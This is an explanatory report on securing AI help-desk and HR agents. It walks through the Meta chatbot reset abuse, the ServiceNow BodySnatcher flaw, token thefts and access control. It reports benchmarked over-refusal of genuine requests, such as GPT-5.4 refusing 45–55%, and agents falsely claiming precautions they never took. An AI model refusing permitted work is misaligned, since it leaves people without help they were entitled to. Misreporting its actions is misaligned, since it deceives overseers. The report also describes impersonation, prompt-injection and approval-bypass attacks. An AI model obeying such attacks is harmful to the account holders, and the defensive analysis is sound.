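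Two-factor login protected accounts even after the tool had issued a reset. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers had bypassed it entirely, but both Meta's letter and the attackers contradicted this. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with two-factor login. However, some help-desk agents can also remove a lost phone and enrol a new one, so an impostor who fooled such an agent could get past both factors.

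Press reports and Meta differ on what went wrong. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attackers say they asked the chatbot to change the email address and it did. Krebs on Security quotes a researcher who says chatbots, like support staff, are eager to help and open to persuasion. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account.

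If the chatbot was persuaded, Meta would need to make it harder to persuade, with firmer instructions or training against impostors. But if the check was missing, these changes would leave the bug in place for anyone who found another way to reach that code. Repairing the check helps in both cases, because even a persuaded chatbot could not send the link to a stranger. Meta promised to make this repair before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes. The measures it listed did not include making the model more resistant to persuasion.

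Meta's explanation fits the video better, since the attacker in it used no elaborate story. But it doesn't excuse the tool's design, which let the person requesting a reset choose where the link would go and relied on other code to reject a bad address. A safer tool would take only the account name and always send the link to the address on file, so the model couldn't supply a wrong one. The drawback is that people who have lost access to their old email, who are among those a recovery tool is supposed to help, would need another way to reset their passwords.

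The abuse went on for 44 days. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began to spread on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the problem. The publicity may have alerted the company. By then, thousands of reset links had gone to addresses with no previous connection to the accounts, a pattern that a simple automatic alarm could have caught.

### How often agents give way

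*SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026), a benchmark from November, measures how well agents resist social engineering. It tests personal agents, which manage one user's money, messages and passwords, against an attacker who poses as somebody the user trusts, such as a parent or a colleague. The results don't transfer directly to a help-desk agent, which serves thousands of people and whose attacker poses as one of them, but they do show whether a model with tools checks a stranger's story before acting on it.

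The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, set in a simulated world of more than 30 applications. The attacker is a language model, GPT-5.4, that can only send messages to the agent. It changes tactics when the agent refuses, for instance from urgency to emotional pressure. In one task the attacker pretends to be the user's mother at a hospital, asks for $50 for parking and food, and gradually raises the request to a $500 bill on a fake payment page. An attack succeeds if the agent transfers money or leaks sensitive information such as a password.

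Attacks succeeded against every model some of the time, in 16.9% to 84.3% of Chinese tasks across 11 models and in 38.8% to 94.4% of English tasks across 10. GPT-6 had the lowest rate in Chinese, but He and colleagues did not test it in English. In the workplace tasks, which are the closest to a help desk, the average attack success rate was 31.7% in Chinese and 65.0% in English. A company whose staff write to the agent in several languages would need to test it in each of them.

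The agents rarely checked what they were told, even when they had the tools to do so. In the Chinese-language tests, they verified between 6.7% and 31.6% of the claims that called for it. More checking didn't guarantee a better outcome. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often but still fell for 75.0% of the attacks, while GPT-5.4 checked only 9.5% of those claims and fell for 18.1% of the attacks. GPT-5.4 seems to have resisted more attacks by refusing many requests, since it also refused 45% of genuine requests in a separate test.

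The tasks come in four levels of difficulty. At the lower two, the attacker knows little and the agent can, for example, phone the real mother. At the third, the attacker knows the family's medical history and nobody answers the phone. The attacks' success rate rose sharply at this level, and He and colleagues conclude that open channels for checking are the main defence. They may be right, but the attacker's knowledge increases at the same step, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. At the fourth level, an accomplice controls the channel and confirms the story. Some agents made the call, believed the answer and went ahead with more confidence. The same would happen if a help-desk agent checked a request by writing to Helen's hijacked mailbox.

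He and colleagues also added a safety prompt telling two models to be careful. They ran the tasks with social engineering alone and again with prompt injection added, in which the attacker's messages also contained commands, such as to ignore the safety rules. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and language | Social engineering, no safety prompt | Social engineering, safety prompt | Injection added, no safety prompt | Injection added, safety prompt |
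|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 18.1% | 0.6% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, English | 43.1% | 16.3% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5, Chinese | 61.8% | 36.9% | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5, English | 53.7% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |

The safety prompt helped a lot against plain deception but much less once the attacker added injected commands. The lowest attack success rate, 0.6% (one success in 160 tasks), rose to 45.0% with injection, which a real attacker is free to use. The prompt also made GPT-5.4 refuse 55% of genuine requests, up from 45%.

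Injection didn't always help the attacker. Against Opus 4.6, it lowered the success rate of attacks in Chinese from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the crude commands made the model more cautious.

Some agents also reported precautions they had not taken, such as calling the police. In Chinese, GLM-5 made 221 of these false claims with the safety prompt and 187 without it. A help desk agent might likewise falsely claim to have confirmed a request with Helen's manager. The reset system should therefore act only on a record from the tool that made the check, not on the agent's word.

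Training worked better than instructions for one small model. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, rewarding it for checking claims. Attack success in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, and the trained model refused only 5% of genuine requests. That is a real improvement, but the remaining success rate would still be very useful to a thief.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which agents refused an impersonator. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to mislead agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. But in another case somebody spoofed an owner's identity, and the study also found agents obeying people who were not their owners. The researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not measure how often it happened, so the refusal shows that an agent can resist impersonation,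 but is little evidence of how one would respond to the next attempt.

The definition of safe behavior used in a test also matters. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on conversations about renting a home, most of them scams. None of the models explicitly endorsed an unsafe request, but the share of scams in which a model advised checking, gave a warning or told the user to stop ranged from 0% to 96.3%. A company that tested only for bad advice would pass a model that never intervened. Such a model would not stop an impersonator at a help desk where resets go ahead by default.

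### Proof that does not depend on the story

NIST's recovery rules rely on things the real account holder arranged in advance. Helen can use a saved recovery code, a long random string that she prints when she opens the account and keeps at home. The company can also send an issued code, which is shorter but has at least six digits, to an address she registered earlier. An issued code expires after 10 minutes if sent by text message or voice call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous United States. Helen can also name a trusted person to receive a code for her. If none of these works, she can repeat part of the identity proofing from when the company hired her, and someone compares the result with the original record.

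To recover an account at NIST's middle level of security, which requires two factors, a person needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code and a factor that still works, or repeated identity proofing. Helen still knows her password, so the printed code in her kitchen drawer would restore her access. The payroll thieves who called for a password reset and then for a new second factor would have needed two codes on the first call. On the second, they would have had the password but still needed one code. At the highest level, a person whose identity the company originally checked in person with biometrics must match the fingerprint or face recorded then.

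A conversation with a support representative isn't one of the four standard methods, but NIST allows it as an addition if the organisation has analysed the risk and documented the method. This suggests limiting the AI agent to explaining what Helen needs and passing her code to the identity system, which accepts or rejects it. The agent cannot override a rejection, however convincing the caller's story is.

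NIST's rules require the account holder to confirm a new recovery address with a code before the organisation relies on it for recovery. Meta's tool sent a link to an address first supplied during the recovery itself. Companies should also be wary of recent changes to contact details, because an attacker inside Helen's account could replace her phone number and ask for the reset a day later. NIST also requires organisations to notify the account holder after every recovery and to keep at least two addresses on file for these notices, which gives the real Helen some chance to object.

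An out-of-band check can help when the employee has no codes. *Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) recommends hanging up and calling back on the number in the company directory, never one that the caller supplies. This defeats a cloned voice, because the call goes to the real Helen, but it fails after a SIM swap. It also fails in the situation that made Helen call, because her phone is in the taxi. The help desk could then call her manager, who can speak to her on a video call and ask about something they did together last week. The manager may be better than a stranger at noticing a clone, though the voice studies did not test this.

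The remaining option is for Helen to go to an office and show her badge or passport to someone who can authorise a temporary code. This is slow and doesn't suit remote staff, but an attacker can't do it on a large scale from another country. IDPro writes in a practitioners' guide to digital identity that attackers can still cheat physical checks, but that doing so at scale is much harder.

Consumer services can be stricter than employers about account recovery. IDPro's guide gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes loses the account permanently. An employer can't permanently lock out an employee who loses all three, so it needs a last-resort way to restore access.

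### How many genuine employees a check stops

Nearly everyone who asks for a password reset is honest, so even a good check can stop many more genuine employees than impostors. In a hypothetical example, a large company handles 10,000 resets a year, of which five are frauds. Its check catches 95% of impostors and wrongly stops 2% of genuine employees, so each year it stops about five impostors and 200 genuine employees.

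| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine employees | about 200 | about 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Impostors | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |

The check does its job, letting through one impostor every four years on average. But it halts about 200 genuine employees a year to do so. The chance that a stopped person is an impostor is

4.75 / (4.75 + 199.9) ≈ 2.3%

or about one in 43. Staff who deal with the stopped requests will meet dozens of annoyed colleagues for each thief, and they may come to treat the check as a nuisance and wave people through. If they wrongly clear half of the impostors, the company's real detection rate falls from 95% to 47.5%.

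The value of the check depends on how much a fraud would cost. If each wrongly stopped employee costs the company $150 in lost time, the total is about $30,000 a year, and the check saves money if the average fraud would cost more than about $6,300. One diverted pay cheque of $3,000 is below that threshold, but an intrusion on the scale that Clorox alleges would exceed it many thousands of times over. A company could therefore reasonably accept weaker proof of identity from a purchasing analyst than from a system administrator.

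A second check for those who fail the first helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it clears all but four of the 200 genuine employees and still stops about 4.5 of the five impostors. More than half of the people who fail both are then impostors, so staff have good reason to take the result seriously. Independence is hard to achieve, however. Two sets of questions about Helen's employment are not independent, because an impostor with her HR file passes both. A printed code and a visit to the office are closer to independent because they have little in common.

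The over-cautious models in SEA would do far worse than this example. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of the genuine requests in that benchmark, and an agent that refused genuine resets at the same rate would block about 4,500 employees a year. The rate for resets could be quite different, since the benchmark's requests mostly concerned money. A company that tests its agent only with impostors would not learn how often it refuses genuine employees.

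## Credentials that connect agents to other systems

Agents use credentials to access the HR system, the identity directory and the chat service. An attacker who has a copy of the right credential may be able to send requests in the agent's place, without having to fool the help desk.

Suppose Helen Marsh asks for a new monitor in her company's chat service, and a small program called a connector passes her message to the help-desk software. That software must verify both that the message came from the company's own connector and that Helen wrote it. A secret shared by the connector and the help-desk software can prove only the first, because the connector sends the same secret no matter who wrote the message.

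Account linking, which matches a user of one system to an account in another, is supposed to fill this gap. In a careful version, Helen logs in through single sign-on the first time she writes to the help desk from the chat service, and the software records that both accounts are hers. In a quicker version, the connector reports an email address and the software treats the sender as the owner of that address. Suppliers like the quicker version because Helen has nothing extra to do, but anyone who obtains the connector's secret can report any address.

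| Credential | What it shows the receiving system | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| API key, a long string issued to a program | an approved program sent the request | whatever the program may do, until someone replaces the key |
| Service account login | a particular agent sent the request | everything the agent's account may do |
| Access token | a person or administrator granted the program this access | use that access until the token expires |
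| Refresh token | the program may fetch new access tokens | keep fetching them until it expires or someone cancels it |

Many systems accept these credentials from anyone who presents them. Multi-factor authentication offers little protection, because a thief who copies a token after login can use it without passing that check.

### The ServiceNow flaw

Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider with no ServiceNow account could become an administrator of a customer's system, starting from an existing administrator's email address. AppOmni named the flaw (CVE-2025-12420) BodySnatcher and published a detailed account of how it works.

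ServiceNow lets outside chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams pass messages to Virtual Agent, its scripted chatbot. Each connection's settings contain the connector's secret and the rule for linking users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow opened this route to outside AI agents, it shipped new connections with two faults. Every customer's copy had the same secret, which never changed, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer with those connections. The linking rule also required only an email address. ServiceNow therefore treated anyone who sent the secret and an administrator's email address as that administrator for the rest of the conversation, without requiring a password or a second factor.

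AppOmni considers these two faults fairly minor by themselves. An attacker could use them to write to a customer's support staff as an administrator, but couldn't read the replies, which went to a preset address. This assessment may understate the danger, because an attacker who gets staff to comply doesn't need to read their replies. In AppOmni's own example, the attacker asks staff to open an account for a contractor and tells them they can close the chat afterwards.

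The attacker could also start AI agents, which made the flaw far more serious. ServiceNow's official interface for outside agents requires a login. Costello identified the internal workflow it uses to start an agent and found that the chat route would start the same workflow without a login. The agent only had to be active, and the impersonated user had to have the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that an agent could run only after an administrator had deployed it to a chat channel.

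One suitable agent was an example included with ServiceNow's Now Assist AI software. It had a tool that could create a record in any table, including the tables where ServiceNow keeps user accounts and their roles. Posing as the administrator, Costello told the agent to create a new user and give it the administrator role. The tool's settings required human approval, so the agent asked for confirmation before each step, but it asked the person in the conversation, who was Costello. Costello couldn't see the questions, and each time waited a few seconds before telling the agent to proceed. Costello then got a password for the new account through the ordinary forgotten-password page.

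AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own. The fixes replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. ServiceNow published an advisory in January 2026 that rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News, which reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

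AppOmni has a commercial interest in making the flaw sound serious, and its write-up promotes its own product for protecting ServiceNow agents. It calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but doesn't compare it to any others. The central finding isn't in doubt, since ServiceNow credited Costello and fixed the flaw within a week. MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-12420*, describes the flaw in more restrained terms, as letting an outsider impersonate a user and do what that user is entitled to do. It doesn't mention agents creating administrators.

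Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they received the example agent by default. According to AppOmni's write-up, the agent came with the Now Assist AI application, which suggests that the full attack worked only against customers who had installed that application.

### Which single change would have broken the chain

Using a different secret for each customer is a basic precaution that would have stopped the attack as Costello demonstrated it, because a secret learned from one customer would not have worked on another. But it protects a customer only until somebody steals that customer's secret, and thieves stole credentials of this kind in bulk in August 2025.

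Requiring a second proof of identity when accounts are linked would have been better, because an attacker with the secret and the administrator's address would also have needed the administrator's authenticator app. AppOmni says this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. It also warns that changing the setting isn't enough, because the script that links the accounts has to contain the code that runs the check.

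The other possible fixes are weaker. Removing the example agent takes away one powerful tool, but impersonation is still possible, and a customer may have built its own agent that edits bank details or resets passwords. Forcing all logins through SSO would have kept Costello from logging in to the new account, but Costello points out that the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins again or to open a route into the data that needed no login. A confirmation request sent to the real administrator's phone would have stopped this demonstration if the administrator had refused it, but it doesn't protect tools that run without approval.

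If ServiceNow could have made only one change, requiring a second proof of identity at linking would have been the best choice, because it works even after the secret has leaked. AppOmni does not include it in its list of fixes. ServiceNow does let customers require MFA for any connection, so customers who build their own connections can add it.

### Tokens stolen from suppliers

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to possible buyers. Its maker, Salesloft, connects it to each company's Salesforce system, where it records sales leads. Drift held access tokens for each company's systems to do this, and in August 2025 attackers used stolen copies of those tokens.

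Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either place or why it kept the tokens there.

In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. The attackers exploited no flaw in Salesforce, which accepted the tokens as if Drift had sent them. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive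 Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

Customer-support cases were a good place to search because people paste credentials into them when asking for help. The agent-security vendor Cyata reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. A company's internal help-desk tickets probably contain passwords for the same reason. The attackers also queried lists of users with their job titles, departments and mobile numbers, which would help someone impersonate one of those users in a call to a help desk.

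In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't say that tokens had been stolen (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Salesforce tokens that day. The thieves also had tokens for Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, but Google didn't advise customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised until 28 August. A customer who relied on the first notice may have left those other tokens active for another eight days. A group on Telegram claimed responsibility, but Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who led the report, said at the time that there was no compelling evidence for this.

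A similar theft in 2026 began when an employee at Vercel, a company that hosts websites, used a corporate account to give an AI office product from Context.ai access to Google Workspace. According to Trend Micro, malware called Lumma Stealer infected a computer at Context.ai around February. Attackers obtained the token that the Vercel employee had granted and used it to get into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. NHIMG, a group that covers the security of software identities, says the breach affected a limited subset of Vercel's customers and that nobody has established who was behind it.

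This case has far fewer known victims than the Drift thefts, but it is closer to ordinary office work. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents, says the problem recurs because suppliers of AI agents often ask for broad access, since they don't know in advance which tools a user will want. They also store refresh tokens on their own servers so that the agent can work while the user is away. A single break-in can then yield tokens for many companies. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, said that a breach of its management console might have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for AI services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

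Thieves also take tokens from employees' own computers. Okta examined stolen data that criminals released on Telegram on 2 August 2026, as reported in The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026). The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained 44,791 tokens of a common type, plus 2,937 encrypted ones that a thief can also reuse. Most of the tokens had expired by the day of release, but 1,843 (about 4%) still worked, almost one for every three machines.

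Wes (2026) warns in *The account stealing your data may not be human* that a thief's token can keep working after a company resets the victim's password and MFA. If someone hijacks Helen's account, her company therefore has to find and cancel every token she has granted to outside programs, including agents.

### A hiring chatbot and a forgotten account

McHire is the recruitment site that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants talk to a chatbot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours looking for weaknesses, and published what they found in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

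They first tried to mislead the chatbot, Olivia, with hidden commands, but failed because it seemed to be limited to preset replies. Then they noticed a login link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password, and became administrators of a test restaurant.

That account gave them access to almost nothing of value. But they noticed that the site fetched their own test application by number. When they requested a lower number, they received a stranger's name, email address, phone number and home address, and a token for logging in as that applicant. The site had checked that they were logged in but not whether they were entitled to that record, which is a failure of authorisation.

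Carroll and Curry say that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. They seem to have based this figure on the applicant ID numbers, since their own was about 64.2 million. It is therefore a count of records they could have accessed, and someone who applied three times may be counted three times. Paradox.ai says that Carroll and Curry viewed five chats containing candidate information and that nobody else used the account. It also says that the system held chats, not job applications, and that no social security numbers were exposed.

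The researchers reported the problem on the evening of 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next night that it had fixed both faults. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and the company admitted that it should have removed the account. Annual penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, had missed the account for years.

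In a separate incident that June, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's personal computer stole hundreds of passwords, including one for the company's single sign-on, and a login cookie marked as valid until December. Paradox.ai says few of the passwords still worked, but the cookie could have let a thief bypass the MFA that the company requires.

### Agents that hand over credentials themselves

An agent that can read a password may also type it into the wrong page. *CredLeakBench*, an October 2026 benchmark by Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, measures how often this happens. They gave seven language models invented account details for 15 fictional services, such as a bank and an employer's system, and had them open web pages and fill in forms in a sealed test environment. Some pages were genuine, and others were fakes with one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelt address or a certificate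 warning.

In one group of 512 tasks, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. Ahmed and colleagues counted a leak whenever an unauthorised page received any real account detail from the agent, regardless of what the agent reported. They also counted how often the agent did not complete a genuine login. Each cell below gives the leak rate, followed by the share of genuine logins not completed.

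| Model | No guidance | Told the official address and to compare it | Given a tool that compares addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% | 12.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
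| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |

Telling the agents to compare addresses cut the leaks for every model, and most models also completed more genuine logins. Advice to "act safely and use good judgement" made little difference, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it. But the agents that got the specific instruction also got the official address, which the others lacked, so part of the improvement may come from having something to compare against.

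Much of the remaining leakage comes from pages with the correct address but an unencrypted connection, which made up one-eighth of the fake cases. The benchmark counts these pages as unauthorised because somebody on the network could read the password. The models leaked in 81% to 94% of these cases across the four guidance conditions. With the comparison tool, both Claude models leaked in exactly 12.5% of cases, the rate expected if they leaked on every unencrypted page and no others. Ordinary software can refuse unencrypted connections without any judgement, so a company could prevent most of the remaining leakage with a simple rule.

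A second group of tasks, closer to the work of an agent that watches a shared mailbox, had the agent sort an inbox without asking it to log in. All seven models still leaked, though less than in the direct tasks. GPT-5-mini did so in 14.1% of the phishing cases and Opus 4.8 in 1.8%. Opus 4.8 also left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues call this false refusal, which is a little harsh, since an agent that sorts mail might reasonably leave logins to its user.

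The researchers also tested whether an agent that spots a fake link will find the real site and finish the job there. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never did, but it also never leaked credentials. In 722 of 768 cases it raised the matter with someone, which is arguably the right result for an agent handling payroll logins. Several of the models tested are small, and newer ones may do better.

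One of the tested defences, called "vault policy", is a paragraph of instructions telling the agent to enter account details only on official sites. The name is misleading because the model can still see every password. Under this policy, Gemini 3.6 Flash leaked in 6.2% of inbox cases, down from 16.7%, but left 87.5% of genuine requests undone, up from 31.2%.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

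An enforced vault is separate software that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. To send Helen a reset link, the model sends the vault a request that specifies the action and the credential's label. The vault checks whether this agent may use that credential for that action, and whether the destination is on its approved list. If so, it adds the secret to the request, sends the request over an encrypted connection and returns only the result. The model never receives the password, so it can't type it into a fake page, however convincing the page is. *CredLeakBench* didn't test such a vault, but the design rules out the password leaks that the benchmark measured. The vault wouldn't protect Helen's address or bank details if the agent has to read them to do its work.

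A vault protects credentials from theft better than from misuse. The ServiceNow attacker didn't need to see the agent's credentials, because the agent followed the attacker's instructions. A vault is also an attractive target, as Drift's store of tokens was. A company that uses a supplier's vault should ask whether an intruder could copy the secrets or only send requests through the vault. The company can stop those requests by shutting the vault down, but that wouldn't stop an intruder from using copied secrets.

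Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a copy. For Helen's reset, the identity system could issue a token that permits one reset link for one account and expires after five minutes, so a thief who copied it could do very little. Narrow permissions would have helped in the Drift thefts even if the tokens were long-lived. If the chatbot only had to create sales leads, a token limited to that would not have let anyone export thousands of support cases.

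An agent working overnight needs a credential that lasts longer than an access token, usually a refresh token. Limiting the access token to 60 minutes achieves little if the refresh token is stored on the same server. Companies can restrict where a token works. The Hacker News notes that stolen tokens may fail where a company accepts connections only from approved network addresses, and that Google has added a Chrome feature that ties a login session to one device.

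Rotation means replacing a secret at regular intervals, and immediately if it may have leaked. Regular rotation helps less when the thief works quickly. Suppose a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment. The thief then has an average of 45 days before the key stops working. The Drift attackers exported data over about 10 days. A thief who needs that long would have enough time in 80 of every 90 cases, or 89%.

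| Key replaced every | Average time left to the thief | Chance of at least 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 89% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 67% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | none |
| 1 day | 12 hours | none |

Replacing keys every quarter is therefore weak protection, and replacing them quickly after a theft is more important. These figures also apply only if the thief copies the key once. A thief who still has access to the supplier's systems can copy the new key too.

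### An owner for each agent

If five agents share one service account, a company that suspects one of them must cut off all five or leave the suspect running. The account's records also won't show which agent made a change. Giving each agent its own identity, as Workday does, solves both problems at little cost.

Each agent also needs a named owner who knows what it is for and can say whether it still needs its access. When a payroll manager leaves the company, for example, someone should reassign the manager's agents or shut them down, and cancel any tokens the manager granted them. Otherwise an agent may keep acting on the former manager's authority for years.

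The Paradox.ai test account and the ServiceNow example agent should both have been easy to remove, because nobody had used the account for about six years and the agent was a sample that came with the product. An unused agent that remains active is, in Costello's words to TechInformed, "a potential weapon" when a flaw like BodySnatcher appears. ServiceNow's management software flags agents unused for more than 90 days, and AppOmni recommends that administrators review those agents and switch off or delete any they don't need. Some useful agents will also be flagged, such as one that prepares annual tax forms, but switching that agent off until January does little harm.

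A company can only review the agents it knows about. Employees also use granted tokens, passwords and API keys to connect personal AI assistants that don't appear in the company's management console to work systems, according to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026). The Vercel employee used Context.ai in much the same way. Pages (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, recommends that administrators approve such connections before employees can make them, and that companies track which applications have access. Requiring approval will slow some people down, and a few will look for a way around it. Eric Woodruff of the identity-security company Semperis warned in TechInformed against rules so strict that they push staff towards unofficial tools.

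### Standards for agent identity

Most of the standards that companies apply to agents predate them. OAuth 2.0, which dates from 2012, defines how a person can grant a program limited access without giving it a password. The tokens stolen from Drift and Context.ai were OAuth tokens, so following the standard doesn't prevent theft.

Two extensions to OAuth are directly relevant to these incidents. One from 2020 lets a single token name both a person and the program acting for that person. If ServiceNow's chat connections had required such a token from the customer's own login system, an attacker could not have impersonated anybody with just an email address. One from 2023 ties a token to a cryptographic key that only the program holds. A thief who copied only the token could not use it, but one who had taken over the whole server might also have the key.

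A newer standard, the agent-to-agent protocol, lets agents from different suppliers pass work to one another. ServiceNow was adding support for the protocol when it shipped the faulty connections. Its interface for the protocol required a login, but the older chat route gave access to the same agents without one.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, already includes a control that applies to agents. The control, which TechInformed points to, requires records good enough to stop an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", from falsely denying an action. ServiceNow's conversation logs would not have been enough in this case. Costello says they don't show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor, and suggests comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the administrator's usual one.

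In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The center proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, such as OAuth, to agents, and asked for comments. The paper sets no requirements for suppliers, but a company choosing an HR or IT agent can still ask whether each customer gets its own secret and what proof the product requires before it links a chat user to an employee.

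## Deciding whether a requester is entitled to what they ask

Suppose David Cole, Helen Marsh's manager in purchasing, has logged in with a security key, and the company's agent has correctly identified him. He writes that Tom Reyes, a contractor, is repairing the import of supplier records and needs administrator access to the purchasing system by tonight. Cole is honest, Reyes is a real contractor and the repair is urgent, but the agent may still be wrong to grant the access.

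Cole's login confirms who is asking, and a stronger login check would not help because nobody is impersonating anyone. Authorisation depends on other facts, such as whether the person responsible for the system has agreed, whether Reyes's contract is still running, and whether a purchasing manager may make this request at all. The repair may not need administrator access. An administrator of the purchasing system might be able to change the bank accounts into which the company pays its suppliers, so a mistake could cost far more than a diverted pay cheque.

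### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

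Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

The obvious fixes didn't work well. Blocking the compiler from writing to the system directory would also block people with a legitimate reason to put output there. If only the billing file were blocked, someone would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another sensitive file. Tymshare also tried changing the operating system's rules for opening files, but loosening them made secure programs insecure and tightening them broke legitimate programs. The rules were also complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them down.

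An agent with its own broad account is in the compiler's position. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem exactly. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent that uses resource *t* for user *u* is a confused deputy when

(*u*, *t*) is not in *R*, but (agent, *t*) is in *R*.

The agent can therefore make this error with anything it can reach but the requester cannot. If the agent can change access for all 5,000 people in the company and Cole may request changes only for his team of 12, it could wrongly change access for the other 4,988 at his request. An agent with broader access than any of its requesters could make this error for every one of them.

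An agent that runs with the requester's own permissions can't do anything for them that they aren't permitted to do themselves, but this arrangement was impossible on Helen's first day and after she lost her phone.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and Tymshare would give it one for the statistics file. The compiler would have none for the billing file, so it could not overwrite the billing records, whatever file name the customer typed. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a modern version in which a small launcher program opens the output file and passes the compiler only that open file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy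 attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, not just two ways of writing down the same permissions.

For Cole's request, the identity system could issue the agent a single-use permission to give Reyes one role until Friday. The agent could not use it to give anyone else access or to give Reyes a different role. The company still needs access rules for deciding whether to issue that permission.

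### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Under role-based access control, a company attaches permissions to roles and gives people the roles their jobs require. Cole has the purchasing manager role, and anyone can look up what it allows. Roles are easy to administer, but the company cannot easily use them to record that Reyes's contract ends in June, or that Cole may request access only for people who work for him.

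Attribute-based access control instead evaluates facts about the requester, the person receiving access, the system and the circumstances. Cole's company might let a contractor become an administrator only if the system's owner has approved the request, the contract is in force and the access ends within 14 days. Such a rule is more precise but depends on accurate records. If HR has left the contract's end date blank, the rule will block a legitimate contractor or, if the programmer treated a blank as "no end date", let a former one in.

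Language models have had trouble with rules of this kind. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4.1, now an old model, struggled to follow several interacting access rules. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) listed role-based access to data among the company needs that researchers often overlooked, but several tests of it appeared in 2026.

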